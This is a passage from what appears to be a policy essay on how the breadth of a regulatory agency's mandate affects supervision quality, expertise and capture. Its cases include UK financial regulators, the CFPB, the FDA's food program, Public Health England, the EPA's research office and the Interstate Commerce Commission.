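Čihák and Podpiera measured the quality of supervision by the grades that assessors, mostly from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, gave countries for complying with international standards. Their banking sample had 65 countries, 12 of which had an integrated supervisor, a single agency responsible for solvency in banking, insurance and securities. On an index from 30 to 120, countries with integrated supervisors scored about 14 points higher. Adjusting for the general quality of regulation reduced the difference to 8 points. Adjusting for national income instead reduced it to less than 5, and it was no longer statistically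 significant. In a separate sample of 36 countries, integrated supervisors did better on some parts of insurance and securities supervision even after the adjustment for income, and their quality varied less across industries.

Merging supervisors did not clearly save money. Between 1996 and 2003, supervisory staff grew by 16% in 14 countries that merged their agencies and by 23% across all 61 countries with data, a difference that could be due to chance.

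These results are of little help in judging whether Britain should have split the FSA, because the study's definition of integration includes twin peaks. *Integrated financial supervision* (Čihák and Podpiera, 2008), a later paper covering 84 countries, distinguished twin peaks from other forms of integration and found "some support" for it.

Compliance grades are also a doubtful measure of a supervisor's quality, since they reflect its rules and procedures more than its results. The FSA had an excellent reputation before the crisis. In April 2007, less than five months before the run on Northern Rock began, a Treasury minister called it a world leader in several areas, following a favorable review by the National Audit Office.

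Masciandaro, Vega Pansini and Quintyn (2013), in *The economic crisis*, looked at an outcome instead, namely how well 102 economies withstood the crisis of 2008 and 2009. Countries with more consolidated supervision did worse. But so did countries whose supervisors had better governance, and it is hard to believe that good governance made the crisis worse. A more likely explanation is that rich countries with large, open financial systems tended to have modern supervisors and were also the most exposed to the crisis. Melecký and Podpiera (2013), in *Institutional structures of financial sector supervision, their drivers and historical benchmarks*, found evidence for part of this in 98 countries. More developed, small open economies with better public governance were more likely to integrate their supervisors, and so were countries that had already had a financial crisis. (This is Anca Maria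 Podpiera, not the Richard Podpiera of the earlier studies.)

Researchers disagree about whether bank supervision belongs in the central bank. Eichengreen and Dincer (2011), in *Who Should Supervise?*, found fewer bad loans where an independent agency outside the central bank supervised the banks. Both of Čihák and Podpiera's studies found no significant difference in the quality of supervision between central banks and other agencies. Melecky and Podpiera (2016), in *Central Bank Design and Banking Supervision*, studied 124 countries, 25 of which had a banking crisis between 2007 and 2012. Having the central bank supervise the banks had no significant effect on its own, and a statistical procedure for choosing useful predictors discarded this variable. They also found that a large financial sector added less to the risk of crisis where the central bank was the supervisor. This is plausible,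 but with only 25 crises the result depends on a small number of countries.

Melecky and Podpiera count 14 countries that merged their financial supervisors into a new agency outside the central bank from 1999 to 2010, and five that merged them into the central bank. From 2011 to 2013, eight more merged theirs into the central bank. Melecky and Podpiera cite research that attributes such reforms partly to banking crises and partly to what other countries were doing at the time. A study that compares designs will therefore also pick up the effects of past crises and of other countries' choices.

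### New duties for the PRA and FCA

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 widened the mandates of Britain's two regulators beyond what their founders intended. It gave both a secondary objective of helping the British economy, and its financial sector in particular, to compete internationally and grow over the medium to long term. They must pursue this objective as far as reasonably possible, but only in ways that also advance their main objectives. This delegated expansion requires them to promote the industry they regulate, as the Atomic Energy Commission once had to.

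Supporters of the new objective argue that regulators responsible only for safety will ignore the harm done by excessive caution, and that making the objective secondary prevents growth from overriding safety. Critics point out that the FSA also had a duty to consider competitiveness. In 2010 the Treasury itself named excessive concern for competitiveness as one reason for the regulatory failure before the crisis. Ranking the objectives in law gives safety some protection, but it does not determine how much staff time each one gets.

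Pressure for growth increased in 2025. In January the PRA postponed the last part of the Basel III capital rules to 2027, mainly because it was unclear what the United States would do. In June a House of Lords committee criticized both regulators for a culture of risk aversion. In July the government announced that it would shorten the legal deadline for deciding on a new firm's complete application from six months to four. In December the Bank of England's financial stability committee lowered its benchmark for banks' capital requirements from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%. The cut shows that capital requirements had stopped rising, but it does not prove that the growth agenda had weakened safety, because the committee gave technical reasons for it, including lower average risk in banks' assets.

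The FCA's remit was also growing. In March 2025 the government decided to abolish the separate regulator for payment systems and give most of its work to the FCA. In October it chose the FCA to supervise lawyers' and accountants' compliance with money-laundering rules. Parliament brought "buy now, pay later" lending under FCA regulation from July 15, 2026. There is a reasonable case for each addition, since the alternative was often a small agency or a patchwork of professional bodies. But together they give the FCA as wide a range of firms and problems as the one ministers had criticized the FSA for having, although the FCA is not responsible for the solvency of big banks.

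### One owner for consumer protection in the United States

The United States kept several banking regulators after the crisis, but in 2010 Congress moved consumer protection work from seven agencies to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Congress had authorized the Federal Reserve to ban unfair mortgage lending in 1994, but the Fed did not issue broad rules until July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had argued in 2007 that credit needed an agency like the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

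Congress tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from political pressure by funding it through the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations, up to a cap of 12% of the Fed's operating expenses. It also gave the bureau a single director, whom the president could dismiss only for cause. The Supreme Court struck down that limit on dismissal in 2020 but upheld the funding in 2024. By its own count, the bureau had by then obtained about $20 billion for consumers in refunds, canceled debts and other relief. That figure shows that an agency was finally taking responsibility for consumer protection, but it leaves out any credit that lenders stopped offering because of the bureau's rules.

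President Trump dismissed the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Rohit Chopra, on February 1, 2025. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, took over as acting head a week later, ordered staff to stop nearly all work, and told the Fed that the bureau needed no more money for the time being. In April the bureau's leaders planned to halve the number of examinations and sent dismissal notices to nearly 1,500 of about 1,700 employees. A federal judge blocked the dismissals. An appeals panel sided with the government in August, but in December the full appeals court set that decision aside and agreed to rehear the case.

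Congress also made a formal change, lowering the funding cap from 12% to 6.5% in July 2025. In November the Justice Department argued that the bureau could not lawfully draw any money. The law lets the bureau draw on the Fed's "combined earnings", which the department took to mean profits, and the Fed had none. The same judge rejected the argument on December 30, and Vought requested $145 million in January 2026.

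Apart from the lower cap, these changes narrowed the bureau's mandate in practice, not in law. Vought's supporters see them as a correction because they think the bureau had gone beyond its statute and duplicated the work of states. States can enforce much of the same law, but few have staff who can examine a national bank. Seven agencies had neglected consumer protection, and concentrating it in one ended that neglect. But it also allowed a single acting director to stop most of the federal work within days, which nobody could have done when the work was spread across those agencies.

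### Central banks and climate change

Moving supervision into central banks also raises the question of how much power unelected officials should have. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), a European Central Bank working paper, suggests that placing supervisors in the central bank helps protect them from political pressure and capture. That protection also makes it harder for voters to correct a central bank that takes on too much.

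In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued that legislators should delegate a task to an independent agency only if they can state a clear goal that they can monitor, society broadly agrees on it, and elected politicians would struggle to keep to it themselves. Low inflation meets these conditions, because a government facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates too soon. He would leave large choices about values, or about who gains and loses, to elected politicians. Tucker would let one agency have several missions only if they are closely connected and it can achieve clearly better results by combining them. Each mission should also have its own committee, most of whose members serve on no other.

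Climate policy largely fails these tests. A central bank that offered cheaper funding for wind farms than for oil companies would be deciding who pays for the move away from fossil fuels, and voters disagree sharply about that. Elected politicians can make the decision and instruct the central bank. Britain's finance minister did something like this in March 2021, when he told the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, in a revised remit, to take account of the transition to net-zero emissions. The Bank then adjusted its holdings of corporate bonds to favor companies with better climate records. This was delegated expansion, although the instruction came from a minister's letter and not from a vote in Parliament.

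The main reply to Tucker's argument is that climate change is also a financial risk. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, made this case to insurers in 2015. Floods and storms destroy property that secures loans, and a sudden change in policy or technology could make oil reserves and coal plants worth much less. A prudential supervisor that ignored a foreseeable source of losses would be neglecting its core task. Tucker's tests allow supervisors to address these risks, since the aim would be to protect banks from losses rather than to stop them from harming the climate.

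The size of the financial risk from climate change is uncertain. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2021 that weather disasters over the previous quarter century had done little damage to American banks. In 2022 the Bank of England asked large banks and insurers to estimate their losses over thirty years, and the results suggested an average cost of 10 to 15% of annual profits, which would not make most banks insolvent. Losses could be worse than either study suggests, because past disasters are a poor guide to a hotter climate and the firms had little data for their estimates.

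The Federal Reserve joined the Network for Greening the Financial System, an international group of central banks and supervisors, in December 2020, though no law required it to. In 2023 its chair, Jerome Powell, said the Fed would not be a "climate policymaker". In October of that year, the Fed and two other regulators issued guidance on climate risk for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The Fed left the network on January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump's inauguration. It said the group's work had "increasingly broadened in scope" and now covered matters outside the Fed's statutory mandate.

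This had some basis, since the network's members had moved from studying banks' losses to topics such as biodiversity and how central banks might make their own investments greener. But membership had not obliged the Fed to adopt any of the network's recommendations. In October 2025 the three regulators also withdrew their climate guidance, arguing that existing rules already require banks to manage every material risk. American examiners can therefore still ask a bank in Florida how it would cope with a run of severe hurricanes, but they no longer have guidance on what a good answer would include.

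## What breadth does to technical expertise

A bank examiner who no longer has guidance on climate risk has less reason to study it. A mandate therefore influences what an agency's staff learn as well as how they spend their time. Some of their expertise, such as statistics, is general and would be just as useful in a company or university. The rest, such as knowing which old data sets are unreliable, is specific to the agency and loses most of its value when they leave.

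### How researchers measure expertise

Credentials are the easiest part of technical expertise to count. The US government publishes its employees' occupations and education levels, so a researcher can compare the share of staff with doctorates at two agencies. But a doctorate may be thirty years old, and the count leaves out agency-specific knowledge.

People who work with an agency know things about its staff that don't appear in personnel records, and surveys can capture some of that knowledge. In 2018 the political scientists Mark Richardson, Joshua Clinton and David Lewis published ratings of federal agencies' workforce skills, based on the opinions of federal executives. Respondents may also rate an agency by its reputation or by whether they like its policies.

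Retention matters most for agency-specific knowledge, which takes years to replace. But people leave for many reasons, as they did at the American AI center, and an agency can retain staff whose knowledge is out of date.

The most direct measure of an agency's expertise is the quality of its decisions. The Mercatus Center's *How “Expert” Are the Expert Agencies?* reports scores from 0 to 5 for the economic analysis behind 108 major regulations that US agencies proposed from 2008 to 2012. Agencies averaged about 4.2 for naming the outcome they wanted, 3.2 for explaining how the rule would produce it, and 2.6 for evidence that it would. They did worse at diagnosing the problem the rule was meant to solve, averaging 1.9 for evidence that it existed. In one case, the workplace safety regulator estimated that new chemical labels would reduce illnesses, injuries and deaths by 1%, with no data to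 support the figure.

These scores cover only one kind of expertise. An agency's chemists may understand a substance very well while its economists write a poor analysis of the rule. The reviewers also saw only the published document, and officials sometimes write the analysis after their superiors have chosen the policy.

### Spreading specialists thin, or sharing them

The argument against breadth is that specialists are scarce. If an agency has twelve scientists working on one subject, they can check each other's work. If it divides them evenly among six subjects, each subject has two scientists, and one resignation removes half of the agency's expertise in that subject. At a hearing in June 2026, the Republican chair of a House subcommittee warned the EPA against stretching its scientific capacity too thin (Bogardus, 2026, *Democrats use hearing to slam new EPA science office*).

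The argument for breadth is that an agency can share people and equipment across subjects. Suppose two laboratories each need six analysts in a normal month and ten in a busy one. Separate agencies would need twenty analysts between them to cover their busy months. If the busy months never coincide, a combined agency needs only sixteen. This works only if the analysts can do both kinds of work. A statistician can move from air pollution to pesticides fairly easily, but an expert on salmonella can't review a heart drug.

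A broad agency may also attract better experts, because a toxicologist who wants to influence policy can do more at an agency where the same findings affect rules on water, food packaging and factory emissions. But someone who cares about only one of those subjects might prefer a small agency whose director cares about it too.

### Why officials become experts

Both arguments assume that specialists will learn what their work requires. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask why they would make the effort. Mastering a policy field is hard, civil service pay barely rewards it, and much of the knowledge is worth little elsewhere. An official who masters one may then lose the job, or see politicians use that expertise for policies the official dislikes.

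Their model is a two-period game between a legislature and an official. A "zealot" cares about policy, a "slacker" cares only about pay, and the legislature can't tell which it has hired. The legislature lets the official choose any policy from −D to D, where D is the amount of discretion. The outcome is the chosen policy plus a random shock, such as an unexpected side effect. An official who becomes an expert, at a cost c, learns the shock before choosing and can adjust for it. The legislature wants an outcome of zero, while a zealot wants a different outcome.

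After the first period, the official can take an outside job that pays w, which is more than the government wage r, or try to stay. An official who tries to stay succeeds with probability p. Slackers never train and always leave, because expertise would not raise their pay. The condition for a zealot to train can be written as:

c < G₁ + p(G₂ − (w − r))

Here G₁ is what the zealot gains from making a better-informed choice in the first period. G₂ is what the zealot gains from staying for the second period as an expert with more discretion, rather than leaving the choice to a replacement. Gailmard and Patty assume that G₁ is less than c, since otherwise even short-term staff would become experts. If p is close to zero, nobody becomes an expert.

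The legislature gives no discretion to an official it expects to be uninformed, because it could choose the policy equally well itself. It may give an expert considerable discretion, but outcomes then move toward what the expert wants. In the game, therefore, either nobody trains and everyone leaves, or the zealots train and try to stay while the slackers leave. The legislature can't get neutral experts to carry out its wishes, because nothing it can offer would make a slacker train.

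This kind of expertise requires both job security, which gives a zealot time to use the training, and discretion, which makes that time worthwhile. In the model, each zealot also has less reason to train when zealots are very common, because a replacement would probably do the work anyway.

The reasoning applies only to knowledge that is at least partly specific to the agency, since the ordinary labor market rewards portable skills. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy* describes how American politicians chose an expert named Uhler to run the Steamboat Inspection Service while they were still filling the Post Office with loyalists. They may have been able to find an expert without offering a secure civil service career because people could learn about steamboats outside government.

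Portable skills create a different difficulty because other employers will pay for them. Doherty (2013) argues in *Seeking Experts or Agents of Control* that security and discretion may then not be enough to keep good staff. A medical researcher who wants to help patients can do so at a university or drug company, often for more money or prestige than the FDA offers. Agency heads can borrow expertise through advisory committees. Some committees make learning easier for the staff by answering technical questions, while others review the staff's work in public, which makes ignorance more embarrassing. In 2010 US agencies had 1,007 advisory committees of all kinds, 446 of them created by agency heads. Doherty's statistical tests support the view that agency heads set up technical committees to add expertise.

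Such committees should help broad agencies most, because they can cover subjects that don't justify a permanent specialist. They are less useful for knowledge that comes only from doing the agency's work every day.

### When the remit keeps changing

In the model, p is the chance of keeping a job. Civil servants can also stay in their jobs but stop working on their subject, for example when a minister moves the work elsewhere. Gailmard and Patty do not analyze this case, but similar reasoning should apply, because zealots who can no longer affect a policy lose the main benefit of learning about it.

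Suppose that training costs a specialist $100,000 in time and lost earnings, and that influence over policy is worth $40,000 a year to them for five years. With a secure remit, the training returns $200,000. Now suppose that at the end of each year there is a 50% chance that the government removes the subject permanently. The specialist is certain of the first year's influence, has half a chance of the second year's, a quarter of a chance of the third year's, and so on:

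$40,000 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625) = $77,500

This is less than the training costs, so the specialist does not train. A smaller risk can be tolerable:

| Yearly chance of removal | Expected return | Does the specialist train? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200,000 | Yes |
| 20% | $134,500 | Yes |
| 35% | $101,000 | Just barely |
| 50% | $77,500 | No |

We can add breadth to the example by assuming that a specialist in a broad agency has to compete for the director's attention, which reduces the value of influence to $25,000 a year. If the remit is secure, the training still returns $125,000, so the specialist trains. On these numbers, a stable broad agency develops more expertise than a narrow one whose remit might disappear. Frequent changes of mandate can therefore harm expertise even if each new mandate is sensible.

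Real specialists don't make this calculation so precisely, and some would study their subject whatever the government did. Skills that are useful in other jobs also change the result. If the training were worth another $30,000 in later private-sector pay, the specialist facing a 50% risk would train, since the total would be $107,500. But the agency might not keep that person for long.

### The FDA's food program

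The FDA has regulated food and drugs together for more than a century, and critics say it neglects food. In 2007 a panel of the FDA's science board reported that demands on the agency's scientists far exceeded their capacity. Over the previous two decades, Congress had passed more than a hundred laws affecting the agency's work, often without providing money to carry them out.

The complaints became much louder in 2022. In February Abbott, a leading maker of infant formula, closed a factory in Michigan after several babies who had consumed its formula fell ill, and a national shortage followed. A former employee had sent the FDA a complaint about the factory the previous October, but the agency's deputy commissioner for food said it did not reach him until February. Pressure from Congress and the press then led Commissioner Robert Califf to request an outside review, according to the Congressional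 Research Service's *FDA's Independent Evaluation of Its Food Safety Programs*. He asked the Reagan-Udall Foundation, which Congress had created to support the FDA's work, to convene the experts.

Their report, published that December, found that no single official was in charge of food. The food center, a separate food policy office and the inspectors all had different leaders, and staff tended to put off difficult decisions. One option in the report was to move food regulation from the FDA to a new agency.

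Califf chose to keep food in the FDA. From October 1, 2024, a reorganization put most of the food work under one deputy commissioner, Jim Jones. This could have been a useful experiment, because it changed the agency's internal structure but not its breadth. But in February 2025 Jones resigned over the dismissal of 89 people from the program, including specialists in infant formula and food chemicals. Any later change in the program's performance could be due to the new structure or to the loss of staff.

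The 2022 review is better evidence of neglect and slow decisions than of ignorance. Breadth may have contributed to the neglect, since drug companies expect decisions by a deadline and an agency's leaders have limited attention. Money probably mattered at least as much. Industry fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on drugs but only about 1% of its work on food, and when Congress passed a major food safety law in December 2010, it left out a proposed annual fee on food companies. The FDA's tobacco center, part of the same broad agency, has had ample funds because fees cover its whole budget. A separate food agency would have had a director who cared about food, but it would have relied on the same appropriations.

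### Public Health England

England has tried both a narrow and a broad agency for infectious disease. The Health Protection Agency, which began in 2003, dealt with infections, chemicals and radiation. In April 2013 the government merged it with dozens of other bodies to form Public Health England, whose work also covered smoking, obesity and other causes of chronic disease. Sharing methods made sense, since epidemiologists use many of the same techniques to study influenza and heart disease. But the merger weakened the agency's legal position. The Health Protection Agency had a basis in statute, while Public Health England was a part of the health department that ministers could close without an act of Parliament.

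In March 2020, Public Health England's laboratories could process only a few thousand coronavirus tests a day, and the government stopped testing most people outside hospitals. That August, Health Secretary Matt Hancock announced he would abolish the agency. Some critics argued that years of campaigning about sugar and alcohol had distracted it from infections. Public Health England closed in October 2021. The UK Health Security Agency took over its work on infections and other health threats, along with the national testing program. Much of the old agency's work on chronic disease moved to a new office inside the health department.

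The agency's scientific work during the pandemic makes it hard to believe that breadth had ruined its expertise. Its scientists had a working test in January 2020, earlier than most countries. In 2021 they published some of the most widely cited estimates of how well vaccines worked, including one that two doses of the Pfizer vaccine were 88% effective against symptomatic illness from the Delta variant. They lacked the capacity for mass testing, which the government had not funded them to build. The official Covid inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza, and that responsibility for preparing was scattered among too many bodies.

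Experience abroad also doesn't support a simple argument about breadth. Germany's Robert Koch Institute and the American CDC both work on chronic and infectious disease. Germany tested widely for COVID-19 from early on, largely through laboratories outside the institute, while the CDC's first test kits were faulty.

The repeated reorganizations may have done more harm than the breadth. An infection specialist who joined the Health Protection Agency in 2003 would have had three employers by the end of 2021 without applying for a new job. Staff learned of the last change from a newspaper, during a pandemic. The example above suggests that repeated reorganization would discourage people from committing to the agency, but there is little direct evidence that it did. The UK Health Security Agency's headcount later fell sharply, but mainly because the government ended mass testing, so it is a poor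 guide to how many specialists left.

### The EPA's research office

The EPA moved its scientists without any change in the statutes that set its tasks, so its case allows a closer look at sharing. From 1970, its Office of Research and Development did most of the agency's research, including work for the air, water and chemical programs. The office generally chose which projects to fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Proposed Reorganization of Its Office of Research and Development* (2025). Congress also wanted some research that went beyond the needs of the next regulation. The House Science Committee's *Advancing Environmental Protection Through Science and Technology* (2026) mentions a law from around 1980 that reserved 15% of the agency's research money for long-term projects.

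The office closed slowly, and for most of a year its scientists had good reason to look for other jobs. In March 2025, *The New York Times* revealed a plan to eliminate the office and remove up to 75% of its staff, as Lofgren (2026) recalled in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at EPA Research and Technology Hearing*. The EPA announced the closure that July, when the office had 1,540 positions, according to Fox 29's *EPA’s research and development office eliminated; thousands laid off* (2025). The agency began reassigning scientists in September, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026) records, and formally notified Congress of the elimination on February 13, 2026.

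Many of those who stayed moved to the offices that write rules on air, water, land and chemicals. Others joined a new and much smaller Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions within the administrator's office. Gwinn (2026), a career scientist who is the new office's senior science official, argued on behalf of the EPA in *Draft Opening Testimony* that these moves connect research more closely to the rules it has to support. The House Science Committee cites earlier reviews that had already criticized the old research office for its isolation from the rest of the agency.

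The clearest sign of a loss is a fall in publications. PEER (2026), an advocacy group for public environmental employees that opposes the closure, counted 339 peer-reviewed papers by EPA scientists in 2024. The number fell by 19% in 2025, and by early May 2026 there had been 61 that year, a rate that would give 183 for the full year. The highest total in PEER's figures was 432 in 2018, during President Trump's first term, so having a Republican president does not alone explain the decline.

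Papers can take years to write and publish, so much of the work behind the 2026 figure predates the closure. Part of the fall may be due to people leaving with unfinished papers. The EPA as a whole was also shrinking. PBS's *EPA eliminates research and development office as it begins thousands of layoffs* gives the agency's own figure of 12,448 employees, nearly 23% fewer than in January 2025. Publications are also a biased measure of this change, since a toxicologist who moves from a laboratory to the pesticide office might publish less and still improve the agency's decisions. But Eos' *Number of Scientific Publications from EPA Authors Has Dropped During Trump Administration* (2026) reports the group's view that the decline may reflect a shift away from long-term basic research, which program offices with rules to finish have little reason to fund.

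The scientists have also lost some of their discretion. An internal memo requires the new office's scientific activities to be "supported by appropriate political leadership", according to Nextgov's *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (2026). Gwinn, who wrote the memo, told Congress that it was meant partly to keep the work supportive of the administration, and that some research had waited while officials checked whether it conflicted with an executive order. The EPA points out that a political appointee also led the old research office under President Biden, so that office was not completely independent. But it usually chose its own projects, and scientists have less freedom now that all of the new office's scientific activities require political support.

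If Gailmard and Patty are right, the loss of discretion will discourage the most committed scientists from investing in agency-specific knowledge, even if their jobs are now safe. It is too early to see this in the EPA's decisions. When asked by the chair of the House Science Committee in June 2026, Gwinn could not say whether science at the agency had improved or declined since the new office opened.

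## Whether narrow agencies are easier to capture

Many reformers believe that an agency that regulates only one industry is especially easy to capture, and that giving it several would protect it. Testing this requires a way to tell when capture has occurred, and people often confuse capture with political control. When political appointees decide which studies EPA scientists may do, for example, that is political control, and an industry may like the result without having done anything to cause it.

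### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a strict standard for proving that an industry has steered policy away from the public interest. The accuser's account of the public interest must be specific enough that others could show it to be wrong. The accuser also needs evidence that the industry intended the policy change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. An industry's gains prove little by themselves, because almost any regulation makes somebody richer, and firms also benefit from officials' mistakes and from rules that help everyone.

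People disagree most about what the public interest is. Engstrom (2013) points out that a claim of capture requires knowing what the agency would have done if it had served the public, which is difficult to establish. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggested defining the public interest by the goals of the statutes Congress has passed. That gives researchers a definite standard for judging an agency's decisions, but it does not help if the industry shaped the statute.

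Suppose a drug regulator starts approving medicines faster, and drug companies welcome the change. If the staff concluded from the evidence that they had been too slow, they sincerely agree with the industry. If a minister ordered the change to please patients, the change is political control. If the companies persuaded the minister to give the order, and the faster reviews let through drugs that do more harm than good, it is capture through a politician. The light supervision of British banks before 2008 is hard to classify because ministers and banks both wanted it.

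Capture is also a matter of degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the regulation still does more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off without the regulation or with a completely new one. They suspect weak capture is fairly common. If they are right, finding some industry influence at an agency is a reason to reduce that influence, but usually not to abolish the agency.

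### The argument against single-industry agencies

The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave an early version of the argument in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He thought regulatory commissions go through a life cycle. Reformers campaign for years to create one, and its young staff are energetic but inexperienced. The public then loses interest, while the industry keeps sending lawyers to every hearing. The staff settle into a routine and avoid conflict, and in old age the commission mainly protects the firms it regulates, even if nobody has been bribed.

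In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler gave industry a more active role. He argued that firms want regulation because a government can keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and fix prices, and that they give politicians votes and money in return. But as Carpenter and Moss note, Stigler's main examples, such as truck weight limits, were mostly laws passed by state legislatures. They are therefore of little help in deciding how to design an agency.

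Two legal scholars applied these ideas to agency design. Jonathan Macey argued in 1992 that legislators who want an agency to keep favoring an industry can limit the agency to regulating that industry. In 2010, Rachel Barkow described responsibility for multiple industries as one of several protections against capture. Their reasoning rests on four premises, some of which depend more on an agency's breadth than others.

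One premise is that an industry is better organized than the public. A decision that costs 50 million customers $2 each might give five companies $20 million each, and only the companies will hire lawyers to argue about it. But this is just as true when a broad agency makes the decision, so it explains why capture happens but not why narrow agencies would be easier to capture.

The agency also depends on the industry for information, because companies know their own costs and risks best. An agency that regulates both railroads and trucking companies can ask each about the other's figures, which is harder for an agency that regulates only railroads. But a narrow agency may have more specialists who can spot a misleading figure.

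Officials' job prospects may also make narrow agencies easier to capture. An official who knows only about pipelines has few possible employers outside government except pipeline companies, and may not want to annoy them. An official with broader experience has more choice. But some researchers think the prospect of a private job can make officials stricter, because companies hire people who understand the rules well, and enforcing the rules thoroughly is a good way to show that understanding.

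Of the argument's premises, the one about political support depends most on an agency's breadth. Every agency needs allies when legislators decide its budget and powers. If customers have lost interest, a single-industry agency may have no allies except the firms it regulates. An agency that regulates several industries can anger one of them and still have support if the others approve.

### Why several industries may not help

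A broad agency usually has a separate division for each industry, with its own specialists and regular contacts. An industry can then capture one division without capturing the rest of the agency. The head of the agency could overrule that division, but may be too busy to notice the problem. Outsiders may not notice either, if they judge the agency by its better-known work.

Rival industries also check each other only when they want different things. Carpenter and Moss observe that firms can unite more easily behind weaker rules, which lower costs for all of them, than behind rules that keep competitors out, which help some firms at the expense of others. They call the weakening of rules "corrosive capture". The EPA regulates almost every industry that pollutes, and most of them would like to spend less on pollution control. A broad mandate should therefore protect better against favoritism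 between industries than against weak regulation of all of them.

Some economists would rely on more regulators rather than broader ones. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) mathematically models a regulator that may learn something a firm wants to hide, and that the firm can pay to keep it secret.

Suppose a government sets a company's prices according to its costs, and the company has overstated both its fuel and labor costs. Hiding both overstatements is worth $10 million to the company, but if the government already knows about one, hiding the other is worth only $2 million. An inspector who knows about both can demand nearly $10 million. If instead one inspector checks fuel and another checks labor, neither knows whether the company has also overstated the other cost, so each can be sure of a deal only by asking for $2 million or less.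 The bribes then total at most $4 million, and the government can keep the inspectors honest with much smaller rewards.

Laffont and Martimort acknowledge that the result holds only if regulators make safe offers, meaning ones the firm would accept whatever its true costs. A regulator willing to risk refusal could ask for more. The argument also requires both regulators to watch the same firm, so it supports overlapping agencies but does not settle how many industries each should cover.

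### Two examiners for the same bank

American banks with state charters already have overlapping regulators, because federal and state examiners take turns inspecting them. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to test whether one group was more lenient. Examiners rate each bank from 1, the soundest, to 5, on matters such as its capital, loans and management. The study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010.

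Simply comparing strict and lenient regulators would be misleading, because weak banks might seek out the lenient ones. Here the law fixes the rotation, usually at 12 or 18 months, so a bank can't choose its examiner when it is in trouble. If the same bank regularly gets worse ratings from one group, the difference must come mainly from the examiners. The rotation is therefore a natural experiment, roughly equivalent to assigning examiners at random.

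According to *Inconsistent Regulators*, federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly offset these downgrades by raising ratings more often. The more lenient a bank's state examiners were compared with its federal ones, the more likely it was to get into severe trouble later, which suggests that the federal examiners' stricter ratings at least partly reflected real risks.

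It is less clear why the states were lenient. In a 2012 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. In the April 2013 version, they instead emphasized the states' concern for their local economies and their smaller resources, and found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the prospect of jobs at banks. A state official who goes easy on a bank so that local businesses can keep borrowing may be making a mistake, but the bank did not necessarily cause it. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the study is therefore weak evidence of capture, even though it is strong evidence that the states were lenient.

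The study also does not compare narrow agencies with broad ones, since both groups of examiners inspected the same banks. But it does support one practical argument for overlap. If only state examiners had inspected these banks, researchers would have had no second set of ratings with which to detect the leniency. The drawback is that banks have to satisfy two sets of examiners who apply the same rules differently. A bank that dislikes this can also switch to a national charter and deal with a single federal agency.

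### Railroads, trucks and the Interstate Commerce Commission

The best-known alleged case of capture is the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which at first regulated only railroads and later took on several industries. Congress created it in 1887, after the Supreme Court stopped states from regulating railroad traffic that crossed their borders. Farmers and merchants had demanded regulation because railroads charged them high and uneven rates. Some historians, notably Gabriel Kolko, argue that many railroads wanted federal regulation too, to end price wars.

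Writers who think the railroads soon captured the ICC often quote an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer. Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the commission's abolition, because as it aged it would be more inclined "to take the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss reply that this was a prediction by an interested observer, not evidence of what the commission did. The prediction was wrong for some time. Congress let the ICC set maximum rates in 1906. Four years later, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Killing the Railroads* recounts, the eastern railroads asked for a 10% increase in all their freight rates, which the commission refused.

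*The Marasmus of the ICC* (Huntington, 1952) dates the change to the years after the First World War. The commission had ended the worst abuses, so merchants were less interested in it, and farmers were losing political influence. A 1920 law required the ICC to set rates that would give the railroads as a whole a fair return. According to Huntington, the commission replaced its old allies with the railroads, which praised it, defended its independence and lobbied to expand its power.

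Huntington's example of the railroads' influence is a 1950 dispute over President Truman's nearly identical plans to reorganize several commissions. Railroad witnesses dominated the hearings, and the Senate rejected the plan for the ICC by 66 votes to 13, while similar plans for two other commissions survived. The difference suggests that the railroads had influence, but on the same day the Senate also rejected the plan for the Federal Communications Commission, which railroads had little reason to care about. Praise and political support also don't prove capture, because an industry may support a regulator that treats it fairly.

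The addition of trucking to the ICC's mandate in 1935 is much better evidence. Truckers were taking business from the railroads, often by charging less. In 1932 the ICC reported "substantially no demand" for regulation to protect customers from high trucking charges. Demand for regulation came chiefly from the railroads, which wanted minimum charges. The commission nevertheless endorsed regulation that year. Railroad representatives helped draft the legislation, while farm organizations, most industrial customers and, at first, most truckers opposed it. The American Trucking Associations agreed to it only after the ICC promised to put trucking in a separate bureau, a promise that Huntington says it later broke.

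This comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. If the public interest was cheap and reliable freight, a law designed to keep prices up went against it, and the railroads' intentions and actions are well documented. Supporters had an honest argument, though, since many people during the Depression believed that price wars would bankrupt good companies and worsen service. If this was capture, the railroads had captured legislators as well as the commission, because Congress passed the law. The law was also a delegated expansion of the ICC's mandate, although the ICC had lobbied for it.

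The law soon protected truckers as well. Existing companies could keep their routes and object to new entrants, who had to prove that the public needed their service. From 1948 the ICC could also exempt groups of carriers from antitrust law so that they could set rates together. Because entry was restricted, a license to serve a route could sell for a large sum.

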